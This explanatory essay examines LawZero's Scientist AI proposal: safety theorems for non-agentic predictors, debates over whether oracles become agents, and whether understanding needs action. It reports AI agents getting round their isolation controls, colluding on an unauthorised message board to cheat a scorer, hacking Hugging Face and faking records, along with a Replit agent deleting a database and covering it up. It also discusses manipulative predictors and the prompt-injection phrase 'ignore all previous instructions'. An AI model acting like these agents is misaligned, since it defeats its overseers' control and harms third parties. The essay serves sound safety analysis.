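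| The model learns to predict what publishing an answer would do | Yes | It rewards a match with the posterior, whatever the effect |
| Later events join the dataset for the next model | Yes | They enter as ordinary records |

The fourth row may be surprising because it rules out training the predictor to prevent disasters. Bengio and colleagues leave that to the guardrail, whose criteria people can read.

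Some influence returns in the last row, because a future dataset may contain a panic that an earlier forecast caused. This is less worrying than it sounds, because refitting a model to past events, such as last year's bank runs, never compares a calm world with a panicked one. The danger returns if customers or managers drop the predictors whose forecasts went badly. The rule forbids that too, but it depends on people following it, because nothing in the network can enforce it.

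Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine listing every possible world and swapping futures among them, in a way that leaves each world's past alone and does not change the prior probabilities. Call such a swap σ. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every swap of this kind. A training process is consequence-invariant if swapping the futures in this way leaves the probability of each training step unchanged. For instance, swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year alters neither the past nor the prior. A training process that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would fail the test, because after the swap it would favour tails.

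The main example is a marker that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. If a predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to position +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and all its forecasts would be accurate. But left and right are interchangeable, so an invariant predictor that pushes the marker one way at any position must push it equally hard the other way at the mirror-image position. The steering predictor fails this test because it pushes right at both +3 and −3.

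A predictor that drives the marker to 0 would pass, because its pushes on the two sides are already mirror images. Bengio and colleagues show that starting the marker at a random point on a circle removes this loophole. They do not analyse the general case, where the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and how many of them the system's language can express. A bank's future, for example, has no obvious mirror image, because a run and a quiet month are not equally likely and so cannot simply be swapped.

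A short proof shows that the exact posterior passes the test. A half-trained network almost certainly would not, so the requirement applies only to the training process and the error measure. Outsiders would still find it hard to certify from a system's behaviour that even this limited requirement is met. The relationship between the mathematical definition and the plain rule against rewarding consequences is also partly an open question.

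### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training without any reward for manipulation might still produce a manipulative predictor by accident. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability of this.

The designers name a harm, such as the system weakening people's ability to inspect it or shut it down. A predictor is *dangerous* if, over the whole period of use, its answers, after passing through the guardrail, raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a fixed limit compared with a system that never answers. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates of risk, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that would take many such errors, or very large ones.

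They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their total error, *J*. Two numbers describe how danger is spread over the bands:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The theorem states that at every step of training

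probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, the dangerous fraction of any band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

If one random predictor in a trillion were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that fraction by at most a thousand, the bound would be 10³ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If training could multiply the fraction by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is no protection. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem shows how the two risks combine, but the claim that they are small rests on separate, informal arguments.

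The paper's argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires a rare pattern of errors. In its example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and causing the harm would require it to approve 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If each error occurred in one predictor in a hundred, independently of the others, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the fraction is so small almost entirely because the example treats the errors as independent. If one predictor in a million instead had a blind spot for slow emotional manipulation, that single flaw would produce all 10,000 errors, and the fraction would be one in a million.

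An appendix drops the assumption that errors are independent and assumes instead that a predictor's total error points in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions and the harm requires errors on 100 of them. On average, those 100 dimensions contain a ten-thousandth of the squared error. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they contain as much as 1% of it is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. But real networks use the same internal machinery for many questions, so their errors tend to occur together and do not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can break down if harmful errors line up with the directions in which networks commonly err.

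As for C_bad, they argue that a consequence-invariant process has nothing to guide it towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental. This is plausible, but it leaves open how large an accidental concentration could be. They suggest checking whether the information that guides training, such as the size of its adjustments, also predicts which networks are dangerous. Researchers could also search the bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The search would be hardest in the bands that matter most, those with the low error of a trained network, because networks with random settings almost never fall in them.

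A simpler result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, *Q* approaches the posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This still assumes that the posterior would be safe there, which a check on single answers does not guarantee. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold without any answer triggering the guardrail. A real system would also need a limit on the total risk, and Bengio and colleagues leave its design to future work.

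### Where could the argument fail?

Training for accuracy might produce a network that contains a goal-seeking process, known as an *inner optimiser*. Consequence-invariance does not directly rule this out. In one of the routes to manipulation that Hudson described in 2024, a model trains only on past records but still aims for accuracy when its forecasts change events. No forecast could alter those records, so this model and an honest one would give the same answers on them and receive the same score.

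Bengio and colleagues reply that their error measure also covers questions about the future, including the effects of publishing an answer. A model that steered events would give answers to these questions that differ from the posterior, which would raise its error. To do serious harm, it would have to make many such errors in a coordinated way, which they expect to be rare. They add that *Q* keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long schemes harder. The weakest part of the reply is the claim that coordination is unlikely, because a single hidden goal would coordinate thousands of errors, as the blind spot did. Copies of one network can also follow the same rule without sharing memories. How strongly training would penalize those errors depends on the exact form of *J*, and the paper lists the properties *J* must have but gives no formula.

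A network may also contain knowledge that never reaches its answers, and AI researchers call the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI partly addresses this with the Explainer, which must state its reasons in sentences that *Q* then assigns probabilities to. Those probabilities feed into the final estimate, so an explanation that did not support the conclusion would raise the error. This method works only when *Q* uses the Explainer, because *Q* gives no reasons when it answers directly. It also works only for knowledge that can be put into sentences. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might contain knowledge that cannot, but they argue that using it for harm would need rare, coordinated errors.

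The Explainer revives Yudkowsky's 2008 objection that a machine which answers hard questions has to choose what to find out. Such choices include which statements are useful and which database to search. Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component make them as long as its success is defined as reducing the error *J*, never as having an effect on the world. This gives the component a narrow goal, but their theorem does not show that a very powerful search for better estimates would stay narrow.

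Another doubt is that the network might learn to treat "*x* is true" as "well-informed people would say *x*", because outside science and mathematics almost all the training data would be records of what people said. An oracle that only repeated educated opinion would be much less useful. Bengio and colleagues answer that one fact can explain many reports at once. If a drug works, that explains trial results, doctors' notes and patients' letters in several languages, so a model that includes the fact describes the data more briefly than one that treats each report separately. The argument is strong for the drug, because trials measure its effect, but weaker for the motives of a dead politician, where a myth that every biographer repeats could explain the records about as well as the truth.

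They treat this as an assumption and suggest testing it by asking a trained system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or someone's claim about it. Moral questions are harder still, and they do not promise that the system will converge on moral truth, even if there is one.

All of this depends on contextualization, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for it but no algorithm. Someone still has to build a program that can sort a large part of the world's text into facts and claims, and the border between them is not obvious. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while the paper treats published scientific theories as claims. Even a thermometer reading usually reaches a dataset as somebody's report. The design sorts doubtful cases as claims, because mistaking a claim for a fact makes the predictor certain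 of something that may be false. The opposite mistake does little damage, since the predictor can still work out that the statement is true.

### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or unintentional errors, and such errors could be serious. More computing power brings *Q* closer to the posterior, but the posterior is only the best guess from the available data. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, an ideal Scientist AI will rate it as fairly safe, and its guardrail will let the answer through.

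Someone could also rig the system from outside by choosing the prior or the data so that even honest answers lead to harm. Hostile questions are a related problem. LawZero expects the system to resist an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" hidden in a text, since it would record only that someone wrote those words. The paper claims only partial protection, and an attack on the program that does the sorting could defeat that protection.

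The argument also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, although LawZero wants to use Scientist AI to check other AI systems' actions and block the harmful ones. An agent that proposes thousands of plans until one passes the check would be searching for the predictor's mistakes. A bound on how often training produces a bad predictor is little help in estimating how well a good one would withstand that kind of search.

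The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time. If every large bank used its own copy, each forecast would depend on what the other copies published, and forecasts that were harmless on their own might together cause a panic. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such combinations to future work.

### What LawZero has tested

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported $30 million in funding, and Be Giant's later *How to keep AI in check?* reported $40 million. The plan was to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading systems. Bengio said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a small demonstration would not be enough for his purpose.

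The 2026 paper proposes experiments but does not report any. A full Scientist AI could not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper trial in which researchers train an existing model further on contextualized data and see whether it becomes more honest and reasons better.

The experiments that LawZero's *Research* describes use ordinary language models. In one, the researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models during a particular sentence, either by blanking out some values or by adding random noise, and then asked the models which sentence was affected. All the models could detect and locate the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell blanking from noise. Developers use this sort of blanking during training,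 so a model might be able to notice that it is in training, whatever text it is reading. A predictor with that ability could in principle answer honestly in training and differently afterwards. The result adds to the worry about inner optimisers but does not test the proposed remedy.

MATS's *LawZero*, a project description from a training programme for AI safety researchers, invited applicants to work on contextualization and uncertainty estimation, central parts of the design that were still research problems. The project gained more resources in the second half of 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, the Canadian government committed 150 million Canadian dollars to a joint project on Scientist AI, and Germany promised 100 million euros (reported by the Polish broadcaster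 TVN24 in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*). In November, Be Giant described the system as still being built.

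## Will an answering system be turned into an agent?

An honest predictor with no goals is a safe design only as long as people just use it to answer questions, and critics of oracles doubt that they will. A few lines of code can turn an oracle into an agent, agents are more useful, and companies compete to sell the more useful product. If all of this is right, answering systems are a step towards agents rather than an alternative to them.

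### An oracle in a loop

Suppose an oracle estimates probabilities and does nothing else. A company that wants a customer to pay an overdue bill can write a short program around it:

1. The program lists possible next actions, perhaps by asking the oracle what a bookkeeper would try.
2. For each action, it asks the oracle how likely the customer is to pay if the program takes that action.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
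4. It records the result and starts again.

In symbols, the program's choice at step *t* is

*aₜ* = the action *a* that maximises *Q*(*G* | *hₜ*, *a*)

where *Q* is the oracle's estimate, *G* is the goal and *hₜ* is the record of everything so far. If the oracle gives 30% for a reminder, 45% for a phone call and 60% for threatening a lawsuit, the program sends the threat. The oracle has no preference for lawsuits, and would give the same three numbers to a student writing an essay on debt. But the whole program chooses actions according to the outcomes it expects, so it is an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can honestly predict agents and the consequences of their actions without being one. That may be true of *Q* and still leave the program around it an agent.

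All that Karnofsky's tool lacks is the step that executes the best action, and anyone who has the tool can add it.

The tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all the resources its owner controls, including the tool itself. If it is cleverer than the owner's staff, the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can refuse, or the designers can exclude such plans from the search, but either choice would mean accepting a worse plan.

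The loop does not guarantee a good agent. If the oracle picks the right action 99% of the time and a job takes 100 steps, the chance of getting every step right is only about 37%. Recording each result gives the program some chance to detect a mistake and recover, so the chance of finishing the job could be higher. Making the oracle's answers more accurate also makes the agent better.

### The exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

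When Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, he argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that people should expect advanced AI to work the same way. He anticipated the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and tell people what else to collect and why. He added that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience showed they didn't need to.

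He also considered that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories about how to build a safe agent, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. This is a reasonable reply to the charity he was criticising, which worked on such theories. But it means that the safety of tool AI depends on controlling the people who have it as well as on its design.

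Yudkowsky answered later that year with examples of software that acts without human approval, such as car software that adjusts the fuel mixture and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they look at, but that in most software human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

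Yudkowsky also denied that displaying a plan is a harmless final step. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. The designers might therefore require explanations that people can understand. The system would then have to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader's beliefs, which brings back the danger of manipulation. Yudkowsky did not rule out that a planning oracle might be the best design, but he thought building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

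In the comments, Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not reason as a person does, yet its interface lets people understand its suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and that working out why it made a particular prediction would be much harder than with Google Maps. Early chatbots fitted Karnofsky's picture fairly well, since they produced text and left people to act on it, but Yudkowsky's examples were a better guide to what companies did next.

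### Are agents more useful?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the fullest argument that answering systems will be turned into agents. The title is figurative, since the pressure he describes comes mainly from users and competitors. Part of his argument about speed applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits how fast a whole process can become.

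Suppose an AI takes 55 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 5 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about five and a half minutes, and the lawyer accounts for 90% of that time. Making the AI even faster can't bring the total below five minutes. As the AI improves, the firm therefore has more to gain from dropping the check, even though the check still takes five minutes.

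People may also stop being much use for checking a program's work. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes, including slips of the mouse. This is less worrying for contracts, because the program may not have all the information the lawyer has. In chess the program and the player have the same goal, but a lawyer may reject a clause because of something about the client that nobody put in the instructions.

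Gwern also argues that agents learn and reason better because they choose their own data and computations. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and each test reveals only whether one dose is toxic. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth takes roughly a thousand tests at random doses, but about ten if the system always tests the middle of the remaining range. For an acceptable error ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε with random doses and log(1/ε) with chosen ones.

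Similar choices occur throughout machine learning, where a network can select which parts of a text to concentrate on, how long to compute before answering and which examples to train on next. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so any agent can act as one. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and it compares performance rather than safety.

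This argument conflates two meanings of "agency". Choosing the next dose to test requires a preference for information about the threshold, but no preference about what happens to patients. Bengio and colleagues let Scientist AI make such choices to improve its accuracy. Most of Gwern's examples therefore support predictors that manage their own computations, which need not be agents in the sense used here.

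His example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is stronger. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing to win against itself. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo's designers could specify the goal completely.

Chatbots are mixed evidence on this question. Gwern wrote that a tool "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". Yet according to Bengio, today's models acquired more encyclopedic knowledge than any individual has by learning to imitate a fixed collection of human writing. Companies still found it worthwhile to turn these models into agents, using reinforcement learning to train them to reason through problems and carry out tasks.

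### Does competition reward them?

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because users want them and supplying them makes business sense. By May 2026, agents were using companies' software and databases, making purchases, booking services and running parts of internal operations with limited supervision, according to The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026).

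Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele* describes a study, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that user reports of deception by AI rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. This is at best an indirect sign of how quickly agents spread, because wider use, worse behaviour and greater awareness would all produce more reports.

Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, that they can need much more computing power to train, and that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption. He also lists a 2019 work in which the engineer Eric Drexler concludes the opposite, that tools for narrow fields will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

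Buyers also suffer losses when an agent makes mistakes. The Straits Times gives two examples. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a customer's database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then generated fake data to cover up errors. In 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the entire production database of a firm called PocketOS, along with its backups. Such losses give buyers a strong reason to demand a safer product. Competition protects outsiders much less, because they did not choose the agent and have no contract with its maker.

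### What laboratory agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an internal OpenAI test of their ability to find security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated without authorisation and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that was not intended for release.

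The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated a week of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

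Attacking another company did not help the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they continued the attack because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check.

OpenAI responded by isolating the research model, delaying its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and tightening its safeguards. The problem was wider than this attack. In a later article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة*, Bengio wrote that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases of unwanted actions by agents.

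OpenAI had trained these agents to act, rather than making them by running an oracle in a loop. The incident is therefore evidence about the risks of choosing agents, but only weak evidence about whether an honest predictor would become an agent.

### Why did the agents misbehave?

Bengio blames the dangers of AI agents on the way companies train them. In September 2026 he explained that after a model learns to imitate human writing, reinforcement learning rewards it for reasoning that reaches correct answers, for completing tasks with tools, and for behaviour that human raters approve of. After training, the model goes on behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Since nobody can define good behaviour exactly, a more capable model is also better at finding loopholes. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) notes that he connects this with Goodhart's law, which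 holds that a measure can stop being reliable once people make it a target. Bengio expects agents to cooperate when their goals overlap, and he thinks better security alone will not solve the problem.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, had already objected to an earlier post in which Bengio said that agents were willing to cheat. She considers it a category error to attribute recklessness to software, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. She thinks such behaviour shows that the developer did not test or contain the system adequately. She proposes legal duties to test systems and report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm. OpenAI's record gives her view some support, since the company failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios'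 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In records that OpenAI published in August, one agent described the attack in its private reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then appealed to the goal of finding a solution. This makes it hard to believe the earlier, milder view that the agents did not know they were hacking. Fortune (2026) took that view in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

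OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another and rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI had never seen a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a similar pattern in a Google DeepMind study of agents working on mathematical problems. Some honest agents began to cheat after they saw other agents' improper proofs pass the automatic grader and concluded that the threat of a penalty was a bluff. But 24% of the agents refused to cheat and took actions such as reporting the cheats or proposing repairs. By contrast, Bengio says none of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted an engineer. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison cannot show why the agents behaved differently, but it suggests that this kind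 of training does not make every agent behave the same way.

Bengio and Dignum could both be right, since training can create a tendency to cheat and poor containment can let that tendency do damage. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during one of its research model's training runs, and that the training reinforced it. This fits Bengio's account, though OpenAI says only that it may have contributed. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

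Replacing the agents' model with an honest predictor would not by itself have prevented the cheating. Suppose a program queries the predictor for the action most likely to make the scorer report success. If that action is cheating, an honest predictor will output it. The fault would then lie in the goal the programmer specified.

### Using an oracle alongside agents

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn’t one". Bengio has since extended the design to address this objection. He also believes training Scientist AI need not cost more than training today's systems and could reuse most of the same data and techniques. If he is right, a company could adopt the design without falling far behind its rivals, but nobody has yet shown this with a full-sized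 system.

An oracle's owner has little reason to turn it into an agent when acting on its answers takes much longer than reviewing them. Gwern's own example of a tool is a system that predicts which chemicals might make useful drugs, after which doctors run the trials. A trial can take years, so removing the hour in which a scientist reads the prediction would save almost no time. The same is true of advice on where to build a dam or whether to change a law. Amdahl's law favours agents only when human review takes up much of the total time, as it does in trading.

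An oracle can also check what agents propose. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) presented non-agentic AI both as a monitor for agents and as a possible path towards safe ones. When LawZero launched, Bengio already intended Scientist AI to monitor agents (Fortune, 2025). Such a check could be nearly as fast as the agent, which would remove much of the commercial pressure to drop it.

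Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and ten of them would be harmful. If the guardrail catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, people must review about 109 actions. At five minutes each, that takes roughly nine hours, compared with more than 800 hours for reviewing everything. One harmful action still gets through each day, which may be acceptable for overdue bills but not for a laboratory that handles viruses.

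This arrangement works only if the guardrail receives an accurate account of what the agent is doing. Greenblatt reports that some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained results that agents had faked, although all the fakes they saw were tests that were easy to notice. The developer must also leave the guardrail on. OpenAI ran its July evaluations with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

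## Does knowing what is dangerous require acting in the world?

A predictor that checks an agent's plans has to know which plans are dangerous. Scientist AI would learn this from records of what people have measured and written, never by touching a hot stove or dropping a glass itself. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that a system can understand the world from records alone. If they are right, an oracle could be honest and free of goals and still miss dangers that a child learns from experience.

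Critics of passive learning make two separate claims: that a system trained only on text does not understand what words mean, and that observing events, however many, does not reveal their causes.

### Words that lead only to other words

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work it out, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know a good deal about the world the writers lived in. Harnad thought a person with no first language could never do it. The dictionary doesn't provide *grounding*, which is the connection of words or internal symbols to the things and actions they stand for.

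Harnad built on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching characters. Harnad was criticizing programs that work the same way, manipulating symbols by explicit rules that refer only to the symbols' shapes. He argued that any meaning in such a program's output comes from the people who read it, as with a printed book.

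He proposed to ground a few words in the senses and define the rest in terms of them. A system would first form internal copies of what its sensors pick up, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Once it could pick out horses and young animals, it could learn the word "foal" from a one-sentence definition.

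*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed his argument at symbolic programs, not neural networks, and was hopeful about a solution. He even suggested using neural networks to learn the features. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the argument to text itself, since written words are symbols too. On this view, a chatbot trained only on text would be in much the same position as the dictionary reader, but with a far bigger dictionary.

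Many current models also learn from images, however, and Harnad's remedy depends mainly on sensing. He does mention a history of interacting with objects, but a system that has matched thousands of photographs to the word "horse" has at least part of the grounding he asked for, even if it has never moved. His argument is therefore a much stronger reason to give an oracle a camera than to let it act in the world.

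### Testing predictions by acting

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, argue that genuine understanding requires constantly testing predictions by acting, which a camera alone does not allow. They note that brains and generative AI both use an internal model to predict what comes next. But a language model learns by predicting words that somebody has already written, whereas an animal predicts what it will see and feel if it moves, then moves and finds out.

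Their theory of how organisms do this is called *active inference*. To stay alive, an organism has to remain within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C. According to *Active inference goes to school*, its brain predicts the sensations that go with those states. The difference between the predicted and actual sensations is called a *prediction error*, and the organism can reduce it by changing the prediction or by changing the world. For example, a woman who expects to be warm but feels cold might conclude that the heating has failed, or she might put on a coat.

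The theory also covers the choice between actions. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* explains that an agent picks the course of action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which in simplified form is

*G*(π) = − pragmatic value(π) − epistemic value(π)

Here π is a course of action. Its pragmatic value measures how well the likely results fit the agent's preferences, and its epistemic value measures how much uncertainty it is likely to remove. Suppose a cook thinks there is a 20% chance that a pan is hot. Holding a hand near the pan to find out would provide about 0.72 bits of information. One bit is the information gained by answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the cook already knew whether the pan was hot, the test would provide no information. An agent that follows the formula therefore experiments when it is unsure and stops when it has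 learned enough.

Because the organism's preferences are part of the calculation, it learns most about the things that affect it. MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024) quotes the article's summary, which claims that purposeful interaction gives organisms "a sense of mattering" and that their later knowledge depends on it. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that future AI might learn what it can do with things before it trains passively, or skip passive training altogether. They offer this as an opinion and report no experiment comparing the two kinds of training.

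*What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference has not solved the problem of relevance, which is how a mind picks out, from everything it knows, the few facts that bear on the present situation. The paper adds that no other theory of the mind has solved it either. This matters for safety because most kitchen accidents involve facts that everyone knows. For example, a cook can know that water damages phones and still leave one in a full sink.

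People who change something and watch the result can learn things they could never learn by watching alone. This part of the case for action does not depend on active inference.

### What the records leave out

Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients for an infection, half of them severe cases and half mild. Its doctors had a drug that helps, and they gave it mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Took the drug | Deaths with the drug | Did not take it | Deaths without it |
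|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases. Yet across all 200 patients, the death rate was almost twice as high among those who took it, because most of them were already severely ill. If the doctors had tossed a coin to decide whether each patient got the drug, both groups would have had about the same mix of severe and mild cases. On average, 22.5% would then have died with the drug and 30% without it.

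Statisticians keep the two questions apart by writing *do* for an intervention:

*P*(death | drug) = 0.33, but *P*(death | do(drug)) = 0.225

The death rate among patients who happened to take the drug can differ from the death rate if everybody is given it. A predictor that answers 33% is correct about the first rate, and its answer will match the hospital's files. But suppose a company builds a program that uses the predictor to pick whichever action goes with the lowest probability of death. The program will withhold the drug from everyone. Out of 200 similar patients, 60 would die, compared with 51 under the doctors' current practice and 45 if everyone took the drug.

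A passive system can avoid this mistake if the files say how ill each patient was. It takes the death rate with the drug in each group and weights it by that group's share of all the patients:

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

The same sum without the drug gives 0.30, so nobody needs to run an experiment. This works as long as nothing else influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' chances.

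If the files do not record severity, no calculation can show what the drug does. Imagine a second hospital where all the patients are equally ill, the doctors choose at random who gets the drug, and the drug is a poison that raises the death rate from 18% to 33%. Its files would look exactly like the first hospital's. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two, and neither would a bigger computer. An ideal version of Scientist AI would give some weight to each explanation and report that it was unsure, which is better than confidently recommending the wrong thing. To learn which hospital it was dealing with, it would need new information, such as the results of assigning the drug by coin toss.

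### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Much of what people write is a report of something they did. Engineers publish crash test results, and cooks write down what happened when they left out the eggs. If a medical journal had published a randomised trial of the drug, a system could get the figures of 22.5% and 30% from it without giving anybody a pill. The limit in the hospital example therefore applies to questions that nobody has tested, or whose test results never reached the training data.

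Passive learners can also learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn this by reading about past experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables and changed the causal links between the variables between rounds. In each round, the agent had five steps to set variables and see what happened, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible.

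The agent learned by copying an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out how the variables affected one another, and chose the best action. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent in worlds where E depended mainly on D. The agent found the new link through its own experiments and came close to the best possible score. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

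A second experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each round. The agent correctly tested only those five, even in combinations it had not seen in training. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. When its prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the same strategies to new cases.

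These worlds were tiny, and the expert whose records the agent copied had done all its experiments perfectly. The agent also needed to act after training, because watching a new world did not reveal its links. But an oracle doesn't have to run its own experiments. It can propose a trial, doctors can carry it out, and the oracle can read the results, much as Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a tool could tell people which data to collect. This is slower, since a trial run by people may take months, while an agent in a simulated world or on the internet can try thousands of things in an afternoon.

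### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Some supporters of embodied AI do not think that acting produces an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour does not need such a model, since a robot can always observe the world directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one broad class of agents cannot behave intelligently without one.

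Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals made up of several steps in order. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from any other, and whose rules do not change. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Finally, let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than

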